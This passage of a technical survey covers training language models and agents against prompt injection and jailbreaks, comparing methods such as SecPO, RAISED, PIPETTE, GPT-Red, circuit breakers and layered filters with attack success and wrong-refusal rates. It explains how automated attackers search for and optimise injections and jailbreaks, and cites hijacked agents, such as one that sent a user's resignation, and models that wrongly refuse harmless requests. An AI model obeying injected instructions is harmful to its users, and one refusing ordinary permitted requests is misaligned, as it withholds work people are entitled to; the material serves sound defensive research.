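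In broader tests, the effect on normal performance varied by model. When there were no attacks, the Meta-SecAlign recipe reduced the share of AgentDyn tasks that Gemma completed from 61.7% to 45.6%. On Qwen3.8-27B, the share rose slightly, from 66.7% to 70.0%, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the recipe did little harm to a similar Qwen model. The amount of training also matters. Doubling it for Nemotron lowered the ASR on AgentDojo from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the model's score on a test of short programming problems fell from 64.6% to 13.4%. Its score on another programming test hardly changed, so a team that used only that test would have missed the damage.

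A likely cause of the loss of usefulness is that the training data contains many instructions to ignore and few to act on. A model can then do well in training by using tool outputs as information while never following the instructions in them. Training can also change a model's responses to ordinary questions. On 500 questions with no tools or injections, DPO and supervised fine-tuning moved the model's next-token probabilities about 30 to 55 times further from the original's than the method Dhouib and colleagues propose did. They do not claim that this drift caused the loss of usefulness.

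### Learning from the model's own clean behaviour

The remedy in *RAISED* has two parts. The original model supplies the missing examples by generating small simulated tasks, each with working tools and a program that checks for success. Many can be completed only by acting on something a tool returns, such as an error message that names the correct record. Some of this legitimate guidance is deliberately worded like an injection. The model then solves each task and writes injections to insert into the tool outputs. Dhouib and colleagues kept 10,000 solved tasks for each model.

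The second part is self-distillation, in which the model learns from a frozen copy of itself. The copy reads the clean version of a task and records its probabilities for each next token. The model in training reads either the clean version or an injected one, and the loss measures how far its probabilities differ from the recorded ones. The model therefore learns to respond to both versions as it originally responded to the clean one. Because the legitimate guidance appears in both versions, training does not teach the model to ignore it.

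Dhouib and colleagues tested each part separately on Gemma. They created the outside data in the table by adding injections to a public set of conversations involving tool use.

| Training data | Method | AgentDyn tasks completed without attacks | ASR on AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| Outside | Supervised fine-tuning | 17.5% | 1.5% |
| Outside | DPO | 48.6% | 2.3% |
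| Outside | Self-distillation | 55.5% | 2.1% |
| Self-generated | DPO | 55.6% | 1.6% |
| Self-generated | Self-distillation (RAISED) | 60.0% | 1.6% |

Compared with DPO on outside data, changing either the data or the method recovered about seven points of usefulness, and changing both recovered nearly all of the loss. When the researchers stopped steering the model towards tasks that depend on a tool's guidance, completion fell from 60.0% to 56.7%, so most of the benefit of the self-generated data came from the kind of task it contained.

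These attack success rates are for prewritten attacks only and are not comparable with SecPO's results. Dhouib and colleagues also tried PISmith, but in most runs its attacking model never succeeded and so had nothing to learn from. They rightly do not count this as evidence of robustness.

In RAISED, the model trains on text that the frozen copy wrote. On-policy self-distillation uses text that the model in training writes itself, so it can correct the mistakes the model actually makes. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, apply it to injections as follows:

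1. The model in training writes a response to an injected input.
2. The frozen original reads the clean input and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that response.
3. Each token receives a score, which is the logarithm of the original's probability minus the logarithm of the trained model's.
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

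Suppose the model answers the prime-number request with a correct program and then adds the anagram. It gives the word "anagram" a probability of 0.5, but the original model, given the clean input, gives it 0.0005. The score is log(0.0005/0.5), or about −6.9. The program's tokens score close to zero, so training removes the anagram without changing the program.

Reinforcement learning usually gives the whole response a single score, which cannot separate the two parts. He and colleagues warn that agents trained this way can learn to abandon a task whenever the data looks suspicious. In Peng and colleagues' tests on Qwen3.6-27B, a method of this type reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 92.8% to 82.5%, and PISmith attacks still succeeded 61.2% of the time. With token-level scores, the model completed 90.7% of the tasks and PISmith attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time. *PIPETTE*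 combines reinforcement learning with token-level scores and a more varied set of training attacks. He and colleagues report that adaptive attacks on three models succeeded 0% to 10% of the time on AgentDojo, with usefulness close to that of the original models.

A model that resists one adaptive attack may still be vulnerable to another. Chen and colleagues' genetic search succeeded in 86.7% of cases against a model trained with the SecOPD recipe. Replacing the simple injections in the training data with their optimised ones reduced this to 34.4%, and PISmith's success rate from 9.0% to 0.4%. An agent developer therefore needs both strong training attacks and tasks that require the model to act on legitimate guidance. SecPO's training data lacked such tool tasks, and RAISED's lacked attacks optimised against the model.

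### The software must label text correctly

SecPO and SecOPD rely on the surrounding software to mark which text is trusted. Chen and colleagues also assume that the library that assembles the input always keeps text in its assigned role. If a developer puts an attacker's text in the trusted part of the input, the model has been trained to follow any instructions in it.

Such mistakes are easy to make because outsiders control more than the body of a message. Chen and colleagues cite an incident in which an attacker hijacked a coding agent through the title of a bug report. In a mail assistant, subject lines, senders' display names and attachment names all need the untrusted label, as does anything the assistant derives from them. If the assistant saves a summary of an email and later loads it as trusted text, it will give any injection that survived in the summary the same authority as the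 user's instructions.

Some requests do not fit a simple division into trusted and untrusted text. A user might say, "Do what the travel office asks in its latest email." The assistant must then follow only the instructions in the email that serve the user's request. Chen and colleagues consider this an unsolved problem and warn against treating an instruction as authorised merely because it seems relevant to the task.

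## Finding the attacks to train on, before and after release

Using better attacks in training improved SecPO's Llama model more than the new loss did. Training rewards a model only for resisting the attacks used in training, so a model trained only on simple injections may learn to recognise those and little else. Meta-SecAlign's failures against adaptive attackers fit this pattern.

The strength of the training attacks roughly limits how strong an attack the model can resist, though some protection carries over to harder attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of generated injections and tested it on the stronger half. In this test and others on tasks left out of training, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

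### Three ways to generate attacks

Every method starts with a user's task and an attacker's goal, and searches for text that makes the model act on the attacker's goal. The methods differ in how they choose which text to try next.

Gradient search uses the model's weights to estimate which token changes would make the response the attacker wants more likely. It then tries the most promising changes and repeats. Tokens cannot change by a small amount as pixels can, so the gradient is only a rough guide and the search is slow. According to Chen and colleagues, the fastest versions take about one GPU-minute per example. At that rate, one attack on each of SecPO's 19,157 training examples would take about 320 GPU-hours. The resulting text is often gibberish, which a filter for improbable text can catch.

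In search guided by a language model, an attacking model writes an injection, the target responds, and the attacking model uses a score to revise its wording. The injections are readable, and the search needs only the target's outputs. Failed attempts are hard to score, however. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) wanted attacks that made Gemini call a specific function with a user's private data. Their judge model could not reliably rank the failures, so they counted the edits needed to turn Gemini's response into the desired function call. A call to the right function with the wrong data then scored better than an unrelated reply.

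A third method trains the attacking model itself by reinforcement learning, which makes its successful injections more likely. The training takes a lot of compute, but the finished model can write thousands of attacks without a new search for each. At the start, almost every attempt fails. The usual algorithm compares each attempt with the average of its group, so it learns nothing from a group in which every attempt scores zero. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) added a second model that estimates whether each new attempt is more promising than the best one so far, so that a failed attempt can still earn a partial reward. With up to 260 attempts per case, their small attacking model had an ASR of 58.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best handwritten template reached 23.6%, with only one attempt per case.

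| Method | Access to the target | Main cost | Main drawback for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Weights | About one GPU-minute per attack | Often produces unreadable text |
| Search guided by a language model | Outputs | Up to hundreds of attempts per example | Starts again for every example |
| Trained attacking model | Outputs | Training the attacking model | May repeat one strategy |

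### SecPO's search loop

Chen and colleagues chose the second method for SecPO because many queries can run at the same time. Their program works through the training data in batches:

1. It adds a simple injection to each example, as Meta-SecAlign does.
2. An attacking model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, proposes eight new versions of each injection.
3. The current version of the model in training responds to all eight.
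4. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores each response from 1 to 10 for progress towards the attacker's goal. It also explains the score and suggests improvements.
5. The program keeps the injection with the best score and shows the attacking model its recent attempts and the judge's comments.
6. After 30 rounds of steps 2 to 5, the program trains the model on the best injection from the 240 attempts.

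Step 3 uses the current version of the model, so later batches contain attacks on a model that is already partly hardened, as in adversarial training for images.

The full search makes about 4.6 million attempts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the whole run took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours. That figure leaves out the computing for the attacking model and the judge, which ran on Google's servers.

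The search also produces a set of attacks, which Chen and colleagues have published. Training Qwen3.6-27B on this set took 7 hours on 8 GPUs, or 56 GPU-hours, although the model is more than three times as large. A team with a modest budget can therefore start from saved attacks, but the larger model then never trains on attacks aimed at its own weaknesses.

### When a more successful attacker gives a weaker defence

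A team choosing between attacking models might pick the one with the higher success rate. He et al. tested this choice in their work on PIPETTE by training two existing attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the combinations and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. PISmith also collected more successful injections, 7,132 to RL-Hammer's 4,282.

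He and colleagues then hardened copies of the model on each collection and attacked them with three methods not used in the training. The table shows the highest ASR among the three, and its last column shows the results for PIPETTE's own attacker.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
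| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

With reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B, training on the more successful attacker's attacks produced a much weaker defence. The other rows are less clear because each test had only 40 cases. The remaining differences between RL-Hammer and PISmith are one or two cases each, and one of these differences favours PISmith. The results show that an attacker's higher success rate does not guarantee better training data, but not that it usually makes the data worse.

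He and colleagues think repetition is part of the reason. An attacking model rewarded only for success can find one strategy that works, such as pretending the user's task is already finished, and use it everywhere. Both attackers had safeguards against repetition, but these measured differences in wording, which a model can produce by rephrasing the same trick or adding irrelevant text.

PIPETTE instead rewards new strategies:

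1. A language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. The program converts the descriptions to lists of numbers and finds 32 recurring components, which form a dictionary of known strategies.
3. A grading model rates how fully the dictionary explains each new injection, on a scale that the program converts to run from 0 to 1.
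4. The attacking model earns an extra reward of *s*(1 − *e*), where *s* is 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failure, and *e* is the rating.
5. Every 25 training steps, the program adds new strategies to the dictionary and keeps the old ones.

A successful injection that rephrases a known trick might have a rating of 0.9 and earn an extra 0.1. One that uses a new trick might have a rating of 0.2 and earn 0.8. A failed attack earns no extra reward however unusual it is, so the attacking model gains nothing by writing nonsense. Keeping the old strategies stops it from returning to a trick it used earlier.

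PIPETTE's attacker had the highest success rate of the three on both models, and training on its attacks gave the strongest defence in every row of the table. To check the explanation, He and colleagues measured how well each attacker's strategies accounted for a separate set of injections. On Qwen3-4B, the score levelled off near 0.20 for RL-Hammer and stopped improving early for PISmith, but reached about 0.60 for PIPETTE. The attack collections also differed in size, so repetition may not be the only cause. Nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement.

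The complete method combines these attacks with its own defensive training. On Qwen3.6-27B, genetic search succeeded in 70.0% of cases against the original model, 30.0% against SecOPD and 5.0% against PIPETTE. Without attacks, PIPETTE completed 92.8% of tasks, compared with 93.8% for the original model and 84.5% for SecOPD. The search used a small attacking model and about 250 attempts per case. SecPO's test used a much stronger attacking model and 800 attempts, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

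PIPETTE collects all its attacks from the original model and then trains the defence once. As He and colleagues acknowledge, this approach cannot reveal weaknesses that appear only in the hardened model.

### Old and new attacks on Gemini 2.5

Google's experience with Gemini 2.5 shows that old attacks can be misleading. Shi and colleagues built simulated conversations that contained private data, such as a passport number. The attacker planted an injection in an email or calendar entry to make the assistant send the data out. The attacker could not see the conversations, so a single injection had to work across many of them.

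Google built the training data in three steps:

1. It generated conversations with a wide variety of tools, topics and private data.
2. It ran three kinds of search to find successful injections. Another model then adapted these to new situations, which produced many thousands more.
3. It generated safe responses by adding a warning to the prompt after the untrusted text. It kept the responses in which the attack failed and the model still did what the user had asked.

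Google then trained Gemini to give the safe responses without the warning. Like Meta-SecAlign's secure responses, these came from the model itself. Google also used reinforcement learning, which does not need prepared responses.

Shi and colleagues first tested 1,799 prompts containing injections optimised against Gemini 2.0. The attack success rate was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5, even though the tools in these prompts had not appeared in the hardening data. They then reran the searches against Gemini 2.5. The training data had included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

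| Tool | Search | ASR on Gemini 2.0 | ASR on Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Tree search | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Rewording guided by the model's probabilities | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Adding random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | Tree search | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Rewording guided by the model's probabilities | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Adding random tokens | 98.6% | 0% |

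Training nearly eliminated attacks that used random tokens but was much less effective against attacks written in natural language. For the calendar tool, it made almost no difference to tree search, which needed 2,160 queries to find its best injection. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability partly offset the training, since models that follow instructions better can be easier to hijack. The two versions differed in many ways, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of training from that of greater ability.

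Adding the warning to the prompt reduced the calendar figure from 94.6% to 6.2%. Gemini 2.0, which lacked the new training, scored 10.8% with the same warning, so most of the protection in this scenario came from the prompt. But the warning was an instruction not to reveal private data, which would also interfere when a user wanted to share some. The tests used the Flash versions of the models, without the other safeguards in Google's products.

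### Training attacker and defender together

Self-play addresses outdated attacks by training an attacking model and a defending model at the same time. OpenAI used it to build GPT-Red, the attacking model that wrote the injections for GPT-5.6's training. In an ordinary agent task, GPT-Red can edit one thing that an outsider could plausibly control, such as the body of an email. It tries several versions on the defender, sees how the defender responds, and submits one. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds within the rules, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.

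Wallace and colleagues often saw the attacking model settle on a narrow group of strategies when it faced only one defender, much as He and colleagues did. They therefore trained it against many defenders with different strengths. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacking model had learned to probe each defender for weaknesses.

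In scenarios from a 2025 red-teaming contest, GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human contestants, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). Against GPT-5.6, its attack success rate in the same setting was below 4%. This is a large improvement, but GPT-Red's injections had helped to train GPT-5.6, and a different attacker might do better. Wallace and colleagues also note that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

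Few others could copy this approach at the same scale, because training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller web agent, with 4 billion weights, in a simulated web. A language model predicts the page that should follow each of the agent's actions, so the researchers do not need a working website for every task. In the first stage of training, one model writes tasks and is rewarded most for those that the agent completes about half the time. In the second stage, an attacking model adds an injection to a run that the agent had completed, and is rewarded only if the agent now fails. This avoids rewarding the attacking model for the agent's ordinary mistakes.

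Hashmi and colleagues measured the share of tasks completed, not the share of attacks that reached a particular goal.

| Stage of training | No attack | Attackers from training | Kimi-K3, an attacker not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.9% | 48.1% | 23.0% |
| After the first stage | 79.3% | 54.3% | – |
| After both stages | 81.3% | 57.5% | 30.7% |

About two-thirds of the improvement against the training attackers came in the first stage of training, before the agent had seen any injections. A more capable agent apparently finishes more tasks even under attack. But skipping that stage gave almost the same final result under attack, 57.0%, so adversarial training can produce most of the improvement by itself. With at most one injection per task, Kimi-K3, a much stronger model, still stopped the agent from completing most tasks.

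All the results under attack come from the simulator, and another model judged success. The simulator sometimes shows values that the agent never entered, so the results may not hold on real websites. In a real browser without attacks, the first stage raised the completion rate from 25.6% to 44.4%. One round of that stage took about 42 GPU-hours, which is feasible for a small team.

### Continuing the search after release

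OpenAI and Google both look for new attacks on products already in use. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. An attacking model trained by reinforcement learning sends each draft injection to a simulator, which returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The model revises the draft several times before submitting it. It has an advantage over outside users, who cannot see the agent's full reasoning.

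The attacking model found one attack in which a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent read a malicious email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. It also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. When the attacking model discovers a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent, prioritising the attacks that currently succeed. The company released a retrained agent to all Atlas users in December 2025. It also uses attack records to improve monitoring and other safeguards, and can feed techniques seen in real attacks into the same process.

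*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google collects attacks from its own testers, automated searches, public reports and outside researchers, whom it pays for their discoveries. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it is new, and assign someone to fix it. A program then generates variants, some for training and some for validation. Google uses the variants to retrain its detectors, revise its prompts and harden Gemini. Because retraining takes time, staff can first block an urgent attack by changing a setting, such as a rule about which tools the assistant may use in sequence. To measure how much a new defence helps, Google runs simulated attacks on products such as Gmail with and without it.

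Gavish reports that hardening has made attacks on Gemini less successful without harming its ordinary work. But neither company's account of these processes includes success rates, so a buyer cannot tell from the accounts how much protection each update adds.

### When to retrain and what to check

The clearest reason to retrain is a new class of successful attack, whether it comes from a search, a researcher or a real incident. Gemini's calendar results suggest that adding a tool the training did not cover is another reason. A new base model is a third reason, because a more capable model may follow injected instructions more readily. A team that buys its model should therefore repeat its attack searches after every supplier update, even if its own software has not changed.

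Retraining can weaken earlier protection. Android malware detectors, for example, lost much of their hardening through monthly updates. Hashmi and colleagues guard against this by mixing attacks from earlier rounds with new attacks and ordinary tasks. They keep only the tasks and injections and generate new responses each time, so the agent learns from its current mistakes. Even so, the first round of adversarial training slightly reduced task completion with and without attacks, and only later rounds raised it above the starting point.

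Before releasing a retrained mail assistant, a team can compare it with the previous version in three ways:

- **Old attacks:** Run variants of every known attack that the team kept out of training, and report the ASR for each strategy separately. An overall average could hide the return of one old weakness.
- **New attacks:** Repeat the search against the retrained model, with the same number of attempts as before. Gemini's results show why the old attacks are not enough.
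- **Ordinary tasks:** Include tasks that require the assistant to act on legitimate guidance in an email, since training may have taught it to ignore too much.

The team should run each comparison several times. In Hashmi and colleagues' tests, repeated runs of the same agent on the same 150 tasks often differed by several percentage points, so a small change in a single run may be due to chance.

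## Training a language model against jailbreaks

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so the same short refusal is a correct response to every attack, and it is easy to train a model to give it. The main drawback is that the model may also learn to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For example, a mail assistant might refuse to explain why a message looks like phishing.

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that jailbreaks are harder to study than attacks on classifiers. Any text can be an attack, so the attacker's changes have no natural limit, as with malware. People also disagree about which answers are harmful, and researchers usually leave the decision to a judge model. Some judge models count any answer except a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is useless to a criminal. An attack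 success rate (ASR) also means little without the rate at which the model wrongly refuses harmless requests.

### Training against optimised suffixes

*HarmBench* (2024), which introduced a widely used set of harmful requests, also introduced Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). This method trains a model against GCG, the gradient-guided token search, which here looks for a suffix to add to a harmful request. Finding one suffix from scratch took about 20 minutes on an A100 chip, so R2D2 keeps a pool of suffixes and improves them as training goes on:

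1. The program starts with 180 test cases, each with a harmful request and the opening of a harmful answer.
2. It picks eight cases and runs five steps of GCG against the current model, to make the harmful openings more likely.
3. It adjusts the model's weights to make those openings less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. It also trains on ordinary conversations, to keep the model useful.
4. After every 50 updates, it resets a fifth of the pool so that the suffixes stay varied.

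The loss in step 3 is

−log(1 − *p*(harmful opening)) − log *p*(refusal) + ordinary loss

where *p* is the probability the model gives to a text after reading the attacked request. The first term is large when the harmful opening is likely and close to zero when it is not.

Training took 16 hours on eight A100s. GCG then succeeded 5.9% of the time against the model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models of the time. The improvement was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, the model scored 6.0, while a comparable model without the training scored 6.5.

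*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) found that the R2D2 model had partly learned to recognise the grammar of its training requests, which were mostly commands. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered some politely phrased harmful requests.

The protection also failed against an attacker who adapted to it. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (ICLR 2025) reports a 100% success rate against R2D2, with GPT-4 as the judge. The rate was the same for several models without adversarial training, so R2D2 gave no measurable protection against this attacker.

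### Changing embeddings and activations instead of words

GCG is slow because it has to test hundreds of possible token changes at each step. A token's embedding can change gradually, so an attack on it can use projected gradient descent (PGD) instead, as for images. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) attacks the embeddings, and latent adversarial training (LAT) attacks the activations, which are the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Both work in much the same way:

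1. The program takes a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer.
2. With the weights fixed, it uses PGD to find a small change to the request's embeddings or activations that makes the harmful answer more likely.
3. With this change in place, it adjusts the weights to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
4. It also trains on ordinary conversations.

According to Xhonneux and colleagues, each attack in CAT takes 10 forward and 10 backward passes through the model, while R2D2 needs 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes. By their estimate, CAT reduces computation over a whole training run by a factor of 299.

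Users can't type the altered embeddings, which usually match no real word, so the method is useful only if resistance to these changes carries over to real text. It did in tests by Xhonneux and colleagues, where PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests after CAT and 40% after R2D2. One model given the same fine-tuning without the attacks became no more robust, so the attacks were essential. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) partly explains why resistance carries over. For a simplified language model, it proves a bound on the error under word-level attacks, and the bound falls as training permits larger changes to the embeddings.

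Xhonneux and colleagues also tried a preference loss similar to DPO. They gave the reference model the request without the attack, because training was otherwise unstable. SecPO later used the same setup against prompt injection.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, attacked the embeddings and four of the model's layers together. On Llama 3 8B, the attack success rate fell from 19.7% to 0.9% for GCG and from 48.8% to 6.8% for prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. The model still answered 99.8% of a set of harmless requests, and on Llama 2 the method took about 36 times fewer GPU-hours than R2D2. However, they still found ways to jailbreak the Llama 3 model by hand.

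### Circuit Breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to avoid depending on the developer's choice of attacks by training on harmful answers. They reasoned that different jailbreaks must all lead the model into similar internal states before it can write a harmful answer.

In their method, a frozen copy of the original model and the model in training read the same text, and the program compares their activations. If the text is harmful, the loss is

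max(0, cos(*a*₀, *a*))

where *a*₀ and *a* are the activations of the original and the new model. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore moves the new model's activations away from those that would produce the harmful answer, and the model breaks off or writes nonsense. If the text is harmless, the loss is the distance between the two sets of activations, which keeps the model's ordinary behaviour intact. Some of the harmful examples leave out the user's request, because a model that saw it might refuse before reaching the harmful state.

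Across nine kinds of attack and plain harmful requests, the average attack success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on a Mistral model and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B. An R2D2 model averaged 31.7%. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, wrong refusals rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama. At 100,000 requests a day, the increase for Llama would mean about 4,000 more wrong refusals daily.

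Circuit breakers protected less well against kinds of harm missing from their training data, and they were tested only on single-turn conversations. Stronger attacks soon followed. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reports a 100% attack success rate for an attack on the model's embeddings.

### The methods under the same attacks

*MixAT* (2025) compared several of these methods and introduced another, also called MixAT, which rewords a harmful request using a known persuasion technique, then applies a CAT attack to the embeddings of the reworded text. The table shows results for Zephyr-7B on 40 harmful requests. An attack on a request counts as successful if the plain request or any of six attack methods worked. Wrong refusals were measured on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

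| Training | At least one attack succeeded | Wrong refusals | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.2% | – |
| R2D2 | 77.5% | 66.4% | $192 |
| CAT | 67.5% | 50.0% | $20 |
| LAT, first version | 52.5% | 61.6% | $8 |
| LAT, second version | 97.5% | 6.8% | $8 |
| Reworded requests only | 77.5% | 6.0% | $9 |
| MixAT | 15.0% | 26.0% | $11 |
| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 7.5% | 43.6% | $80 |

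MixAT gave much better protection than the older methods, with fewer wrong refusals than most of them. But the trade-off was worse on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, where at least one attack succeeded on 7.5% of harmful requests and the model refused 52.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest. XSTest is deliberately difficult, so the refusal rate would be lower in ordinary use. A team should measure wrong refusals on its own users' requests.

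Here too, generating new attacks during training made the model more robust. When the researchers instead generated all the training attacks in advance against the original Llama 3 8B, at least one attack succeeded on 52.5% of requests, up from 25%.

These figures depend heavily on how researchers run the attacks. PAIR succeeded against R2D2 in 59.9% of cases in the tests by Zou and colleagues, 40% in those by Xhonneux and colleagues and 7.5% in those for *MixAT*. The rate of wrong refusals also varies with the test. The Llama 3 model that answered 99.8% of Sheshadri and colleagues' harmless requests refused 36.4% of those in XSTest. Two vendors' results are therefore comparable only if both used the same attacks, budgets and harmless requests.

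### Reasoning about policy before answering

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company used this to train its o-series models:

1. It trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without safety data.
2. It adds the relevant safety policy to each prompt and has a model produce reasoning that refers to the policy, followed by an answer.
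3. It removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and answers, so that the model learns the policy itself.
4. It uses reinforcement learning, with a reward model that can read the policy.

OpenAI reports that its o1 model resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and two competitors' models, and also struck a better balance between the errors of answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The jailbreaks came from a fixed benchmark, so the result does not show how well o1 would resist an adaptive attacker.

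Independent tests of similar methods are less encouraging. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) applied six training methods to four open models and tested the resulting models on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. None of the 24 combinations of method and model improved results on both sets of prompts. The table shows three of them.

| Model and training method | ASR before and after | Wrong refusals before and after |
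|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe | 86.9% → 30.9% | 6.0% → 44.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, RAPO | 70.6% → 17.7% | 21.2% → 49.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, STAR-1 | 26.5% → 71.7% | 44.9% → 14.8% |

Ri and colleagues chose difficult prompts, so these rates are higher than would be normal in a product. They also found that whether a model would refuse was largely determined before it began reasoning. A simple classifier that read the activations at the first reasoning token predicted refusal with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, and the outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. The models were fairly small and the methods were not OpenAI's own, so larger models may make better use of their reasoning.

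### Treating a jailbreak like the plain request

If the decision comes so early, training can target that point. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a jailbreak as a failure of consistency, because the model refuses a plain request but answers the same request when it is reworded. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, correct this by training on the model's activations. They pair each plain harmful request with a jailbreak version. The original model reads the plain request, and the model in training reads the jailbreak. The loss is the squared distance between the two models' activations at the last few tokens before the reasoning begins. These tokens are the same in both prompts.

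Shah and colleagues used only about 100 such pairs and 100 harmless prompts for each of five reasoning models. They then used reinforcement learning to train a new attacking model against each defended model. This kind of attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time on all five original models, but almost never on three of the defended ones. Training on the same pairs to reproduce the original model's written refusals was a much less reliable defence against it.

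This is among the strongest results against an adaptive attacker, but how much the defence harms ordinary use is less clear. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by a few points, and the test can easily miss wrong refusals. The evidence for other work on internal states is weaker. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports good resistance to two standard attacks after training against probes, but also reports that neither attack was adapted to the defence.

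### When the supplier controls the model

A product team that rents its model usually cannot use any of these methods. It can still change the prompt and check the answers. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tested three such defences:

- **Reminder:** A note after the user's message tells the model to decline harmful requests.
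- **Delimiters:** Markers surround the user's message, and the system prompt tells the model to treat the text between them as data.
- **Layered defence:** The software uses both of these, then has the same model review its answer in a new context. If the review finds harm, the software sends a refusal instead.

The table shows the results on Qwen2.5-7B for 300 harmful requests. The first ASR is for a fixed set of prompts. The second is for an attacking model that could revise its prompt over ten attempts.

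| Defence | ASR, fixed prompts | ASR@10, adaptive attacker | Wrong refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
| Reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% |
| Delimiters | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% |
| Layered defence | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% |

The layered defence is worth having if the team can accept twice as many wrong refusals, but a persistent attacker still succeeds almost half the time. The attacking model was small, so a stronger one would probably succeed more often. On Llama-3.1-8B, the layered defence raised wrong refusals from 8.0% to 25.6%.

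To reduce this cost, Bayoumi and colleagues first tried protecting only the requests that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier labelled 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. The researchers therefore protected every request.

Most of the attacker's gain on Qwen came from having more attempts, not from reading the replies. In a sample of 100 requests, an attacker who never saw the replies beat the layered defence on 41. Hiding the reason for a refusal will therefore not help much. A team can instead slow down or suspend accounts that keep sending requests the model refuses, though a determined attacker may open new accounts. It can also put a separate classifier in front of the model, and it can compare suppliers' models by testing each with the same attacks and a sample of its own users' harmless requests.

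## Filters, action limits and certified defences

A team that cannot retrain its model can still change the text the model receives, screen its inputs and outputs, and restrict what the surrounding software does with those outputs. These defences also help protect a hardened model, since even the best-trained models follow some injected instructions.

### Marking text and repeating the request

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes several ways to help a model recognise untrusted text. The simplest puts symbols such as << and >> around a document and tells the model never to obey anything between them. Datamarking inserts a special character throughout the document, so that "forward the invoices" might become "forward^the^invoices", and the prompt explains what the character means.

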